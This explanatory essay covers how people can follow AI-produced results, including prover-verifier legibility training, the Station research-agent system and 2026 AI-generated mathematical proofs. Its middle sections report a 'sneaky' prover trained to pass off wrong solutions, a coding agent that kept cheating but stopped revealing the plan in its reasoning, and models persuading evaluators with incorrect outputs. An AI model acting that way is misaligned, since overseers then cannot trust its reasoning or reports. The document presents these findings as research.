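In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Because two models can share a meaning that people wouldn't guess, a new word's definition needs testing on people too. For example, people could read the definition and then pick which of two answers the word had produced.

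Nearly all the concepts in these tests were also already familiar to people. An exception was "likely", which stood for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Prompting with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. This result measures control rather than explanation. Hewitt's summary of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, notes that the conditions under which models can describe what they have learned are still unknown.

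### Training for legibility

Whether people can check a model's explanations also depends on what its training rewards. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. They then trained a large model, the prover, alongside a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepted. Each round gave the verifier more convincing errors to learn from.

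As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The training therefore made correct work easier to check, but it also produced a model that was good at passing off errors. The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone.

Other OpenAI researchers found a related problem in 2025. When they penalised a coding agent for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. Sheth and colleagues also warn that models can learn to persuade their evaluators with incorrect outputs. They expect this to be worse in open-ended systems, where later artifacts build on earlier ones and can inherit their errors.

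The small verifier is another proxy, and training against it helps people only if they find the same things easy to check as it does. That was true of school mathematics, but the example of "lack" shows that it may not hold everywhere. Rewarding the two provers also requires knowing which solutions are correct. An open-ended system working on new problems has no answer key, except where something like a formal proof can supply one.

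### Limiting the pace

A simpler approach is to limit how much each artifact may add to the last, which Sheth and colleagues call an artifact complexity budget. POET, an older system that evolves simulated obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, already works somewhat like this. Hughes and colleagues explain that each change to a course is small, so a course's ancestry is a good guide to what it looks like now. Even with such small changes, POET's agents eventually solved courses that agents trained directly on those courses could not.

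A budget for complexity requires a way to measure it, and obvious measures such as length can mislead. A one-character change can break a program, and a long proof may contain only routine steps. Limiting the complexity of each artifact also doesn't limit the total, since a system could produce a thousand small changes in a day.

Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their evidence is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. Without a slower-growing project to compare OpenClaw with, we can't tell how many of these vulnerabilities were due to speed.

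Sheth and colleagues say that once a system produces artifacts as fast as its overseers can learn them, more speed means less novelty or less safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is safe only while its overseers understand everything it produces, that they have 20 hours a month for study, and that each artifact takes two hours to learn. They can keep up with ten artifacts a month. If the system produces 15, the backlog grows by ten hours a month and reaches 120 hours after a year. If the artifacts become more novel and take four hours each, the limit drops to five a month.

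But a system that produces only six artifacts a month, each taking two hours to learn, can become both faster and more novel before it reaches the limit of what its overseers can follow. Better teaching can also raise that limit. If a good explanation halves the time needed to learn each artifact, the overseers can follow 20 a month with no loss of novelty. The trade-off between speed and novelty therefore applies to a team already at full capacity, but not to every open-ended system. It also changes when safety doesn't depend on people understanding every artifact.

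### Station, a system that writes for outsiders

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, which combines several of these ideas. Station is a software environment where six AI agents work as a small research community. They choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers in a shared archive that later agents read and build on. At the end of a run, another agent turns the findings into a report of about 8,000 words. That agent is instructed to define all jargon and make the report understandable to an outside researcher who knows the broader field but not the task.

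Every 50 time steps, each agent in Station must also act as a kind of proxy observer, reviewing its own work in the role of an outside human expert. A supervisor agent holds the others to their chosen directions for at least 60 steps, which limits how often they change direction but not how much they produce.

Du and Chung gave the agents research questions from three recent machine-learning papers and withheld the findings. Station's reports recovered 62.7% of these findings on average, compared with at most 20.6% for the other systems they tested. On one task about whether a game-playing agent forms internal plans, removing both the self-reviews and the supervisor cut recovery from 75.8% to 57.9%.

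GPT-5.5 graded the reports. As a check, an author of the paper on planning also graded six reports, two of them from Station, without knowing which system had written each one. The author's grades matched GPT-5.5's on 64 of 66 judgements, so an expert could find the relevant claims and evidence in the text. But this expert already knew the findings, and Du and Chung did not test whether anyone learned anything by reading a report.

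An author of the same paper also rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. Three-quarters of them scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion of a selected set, but it suggests that regular reviews in the role of a human expert did not give the agents an expert's judgement.

Better evidence that people learned something comes from a more exploratory task on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The agents found a setting where the transfer failed, and restored it by training only the second model's early layers. Du and Chung then got the same result with four other animals, so they had understood the finding well enough to apply it to new cases. The agents also found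 that transfer works best when the trained add-on to the model is medium-sized. Human researchers had reported this independently, but Du and Chung note that the pattern disappeared in later work that tuned the learning rate for each size and used enough data. A clear report that agrees with other people's results can therefore still describe an effect that holds only under particular settings.

The reports also leave out nearly everything the agents write. On the planning task, the agents wrote 7.5 to 9 million tokens (pieces of words) in each run, and a report is roughly a thousandth of that length. Reports this short limit how much people have to read without limiting what the agents produce and build on. Under its instructions, the writer may omit negative results and should present the strongest findings confidently. This makes the paper more readable, but someone overseeing the system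 may need to know which experiments failed.

The three papers would allow a direct test of learning. Some researchers who don't know the findings could read the original paper, while others read a Station report on the same question. Both groups would then predict the results of experiments that neither text describes. Comparing their scores with those of people who had read neither would show how much each group had learned.

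## Handling results that are verified before people understand them

In 2026, AI systems began producing hundreds of mathematical results, and mathematicians had to decide what to do with theorems that were true but that nobody could yet explain.

### What a proof checker establishes

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean treats the statement of a theorem as a type, which describes what a program must produce, and a proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel then checks that the proof has the required type. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects a false step however persuasive it looks.

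Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the proof, but they still have to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the axioms it assumes. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the kernel accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n. The proof is correct, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will believe something false. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes this translation between the computer's concepts and people's as the main difficulty with formal proofs. Experts can catch a mistranslation of a famous conjecture fairly easily, because they know what the statement should be. A mistranslation is harder to catch in a theorem that an AI system both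 invented and stated.

A formal proof also may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Alper and colleagues write that mathematicians expect a proof to provide certainty and understanding, and Lean guarantees only certainty. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how people understand software can help. For his doctorate in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud while maintaining code. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because a program can run perfectly and still baffle the person who has to change it. The equivalent test for a proof is whether someone can adapt it to a slightly different theorem.

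Engineers use the same method to prove that software or a chip design meets a specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tested, but it does not cover requirements that the specification leaves out.

### One night with the Unique Games proof

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns connected networks in which every node gets a colour, and every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it can be found easily by trying each colour at one node, because the rules then determine the rest. This method fails if a colouring can satisfy only 99% of the rules, because any link might be one of the exceptions. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell such a network from one where no colouring satisfies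 even 1% of the rules. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If the conjecture holds, it is also NP-hard to beat a standard approximation technique, even slightly, on many optimisation problems.

OpenAI released a proof on October 6, with a Lean version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 major results in the same release and wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Some had no Lean version. The Chinese science outlet 返朴 (2026), in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文*, counted 722 manuscripts and reported that OpenAI withdrew three and corrected 14 the next day because of sign errors. Lean's checker would reject a proof that depended on such an error, but readers of a proof without a Lean version have to look for mistakes as well as ideas.

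Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, was one of the first people to read the Unique Games proof. She had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and he published the text messages she sent him that night. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing.

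She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what the paper proves about one component, the noise gadget. Hardness proofs of this kind typically encode each colour as a long string of bits. A test reads a few bits, after some random changes, to judge whether the string is a proper encoding. The proof needs completeness, which means that proper encodings nearly always pass, and soundness, which means that a string that passes unusually often must be related to a real colour. Astra produced reasonable versions of both claims by combining statements from across the paper.

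Moshkovitz also worked out that the proof encodes colours with a completely new code. It is a recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness", and it differs from both the "long code" and the "short code" that specialists know. The paper also proves the best possible hardness results for the conjecture's main applications without relying on the conjecture itself.

After one evening with AI help, an exceptionally well-prepared reader could say which part was new and what it had to achieve. She doesn't explain in her messages why the construction works, and she still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. Astra helped her find and assemble claims, which is useful but falls short of teaching her the idea. Someone could check Astra's summary by stating the two claims in Lean and deriving them from the formal proof. Few other fields allow this kind of check, but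 even when the claims are correct, the reader may still not know why anyone would try the construction.

### How digestion continues

On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger grids have many more terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The theorem rules out any such shortcut for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least about n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. The exponent grows without limit as n increases, so the number of operations eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other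 fixed power of n.

A day later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson outlined the strategy while stressing how little he understood. Both proofs seem to compress the problem in some highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, a classic technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He could explain how this avoids one well-known obstacle to such proofs, but not yet how it avoids another. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported on November 26 that no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's whole proof by hand. Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, but that further study is needed to establish how widely the new tools apply.

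Aaronson recognised a familiar technique, whereas Moshkovitz encountered a code unlike any she knew. Mathematicians may therefore start to understand a proof sooner if it ends with a known method. Two readers are too few to establish this, and neither had finished. Having two proofs should also help, since a step that appears in both is more likely to be essential than a step that appears in only one.

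People have got further in understanding other results. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes them as writing that AI generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". He says the three carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it before releasing it.

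The unit distance problem provides stronger evidence of learning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Improving a result usually requires some understanding of its ideas.

But much can change within weeks at the current pace. OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. Seven weeks later, on November 24, OpenAI proved that the exponent 9/4 cannot be improved. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson describes seeing the news at a dinner where he and his colleagues were "still trying to process" the proofs of VP ≠ VNP from the day before.

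### Does anyone need to understand a proved theorem?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, argues that solving problems was always a proxy for insight. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can now supply the solution without the rest of this process. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers will damage the field, but accept that AI could also speed up understanding.

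Replying in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects that some AI results may also take "a village of mathematicians" to understand. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part, whereas mathematicians studying most of the October proofs have to start without anyone who understands any part.

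People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials and proved that, if it was true, quantum computers could not answer yes-or-no questions with far fewer queries than ordinary computers on most inputs. AI proved the conjecture in November 2026, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), so that conclusion now follows, whether or not anyone has read the proof. The Unique Games proof is useful for the same reason. But this works because people had spent years working out what would follow from each conjecture, and nobody will have done that for a surprising theorem that no one had asked about.

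*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that people still need explanations to supervise and direct AI, even though insisting on human understanding could slow discovery. In mathematics, Lean handles much of the supervision, but it can't choose what to work on next. According to 张, Varun Kanade of Oxford told New Scientist that P versus NP will still need new methods. To judge whether an existing proof could be extended to P versus NP, a mathematician has to know how the proof works and where it would break. If an AI system made that judgement, people would have to take it on trust.

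### Use it, hold it back, build on it or pay to explain it

Using a formally proved theorem is reasonable when a decision depends only on what the theorem states. The main risk is reading too much into the statement. One of the October results shows that a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently with access to a suitable oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions instantly. As Aaronson points out, the proof gives no efficient way to construct the oracle, so an engineer couldn't use it to build anything. Someone has to understand the statement well enough to notice such limits, even if nobody understands the proof.

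**Holding a result back** gives its owner time to write it up properly, but secrecy can make other people's work harder to understand. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT began to hear rumours on September 11 that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. He and two doctoral students had recently proved a related conjecture and were still writing their paper. According to 返朴, they posted 95 pages three days later, with a note that the mathematics was complete but the text wasn't yet in the state they would have liked. Ordinarily they might have spent months on the writing.

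OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced on September 21 that a new model had resolved more than 100 open problems and that the company was discussing how best to inform mathematicians. OpenAI released the papers only about two weeks later, and they were still very hard to read. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to explain the result. Delaying makes more sense when a result could cause harm, but even then researchers need to know enough to avoid wasting years on a solved problem.

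**Building on a result** is safer in mathematics than in most fields, because errors do not accumulate along a chain of theorems if Lean has checked every one. The chain can still become harder to understand as it grows, since a reader of the tenth theorem may need ideas from the previous nine. If those nine are as hard to read as the Unique Games paper, people may never catch up, and they will have little say in what the tenth theorem should be. A sensible rule would be to let AI systems build freely but prioritise explaining the results that many later proofs depend on.

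**Paying for exposition** addresses the problem most directly, but explaining the proofs takes far longer than producing them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average October result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. For 372 results, that is around 1,100 hours. If one specialist needed only a month to understand and explain each result, the work would take 31 years. Dividing it among many specialists would finish it sooner but wouldn't reduce the total hours of work.

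Mathematicians also have little incentive to explain results that others have already claimed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realised that "by claiming the result, I had killed the incentive" to do so. An AI company that releases hundreds of proofs may have the same effect on a much larger scale. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, calls for changes to academic incentives, publication formats that make room for exposition, and the use of formal proof to supplement existing practice.

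AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, received more than 600 replies when it asked how AI companies should release results. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) notes that authors have traditionally had to understand and verify their own arguments. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, the group wants the companies to pay for grants or conferences to study their results, with outside non-profit organisations managing the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. Independent management matters because a company might prefer to fund work on its most impressive theorems over the ones people most need to understand.

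Funders could also end up paying for bad explanations, since Lean checks the proof but not the prose that explains it. To test an explanation, they could ask its readers to predict which variations of the theorem are true, then check the predictions by having an AI system try to prove or refute each variation in Lean.

### Fields without a proof checker

Alper and colleagues note that AI developers favour mathematics because computers can check formal proofs without human oversight, which provides almost unlimited feedback for training. In biology or medicine, checking usually requires experiments, which can take months or years and cover only the conditions that researchers try. A drug that works in one group of patients may harm another, and researchers need some understanding of how the drug works to know which groups to worry about. They therefore cannot leave all the understanding until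 after verification.

Nobody has a precise definition of "safe" that covers every situation an AI agent might meet, so there is no complete statement for Lean to check. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that a program never writes to a certain file, but they have to rely on tests and judgement for everything else.

Each of the four choices is therefore riskier in these fields. Using a result that nobody understands means trusting it in untested conditions. Building on it can pass a hidden error to all the work that follows. Holding it back makes sense more often because the extra time allows more tests, but patients may go without a treatment that works. Explanation should also come earlier, because researchers need it to decide what to test.
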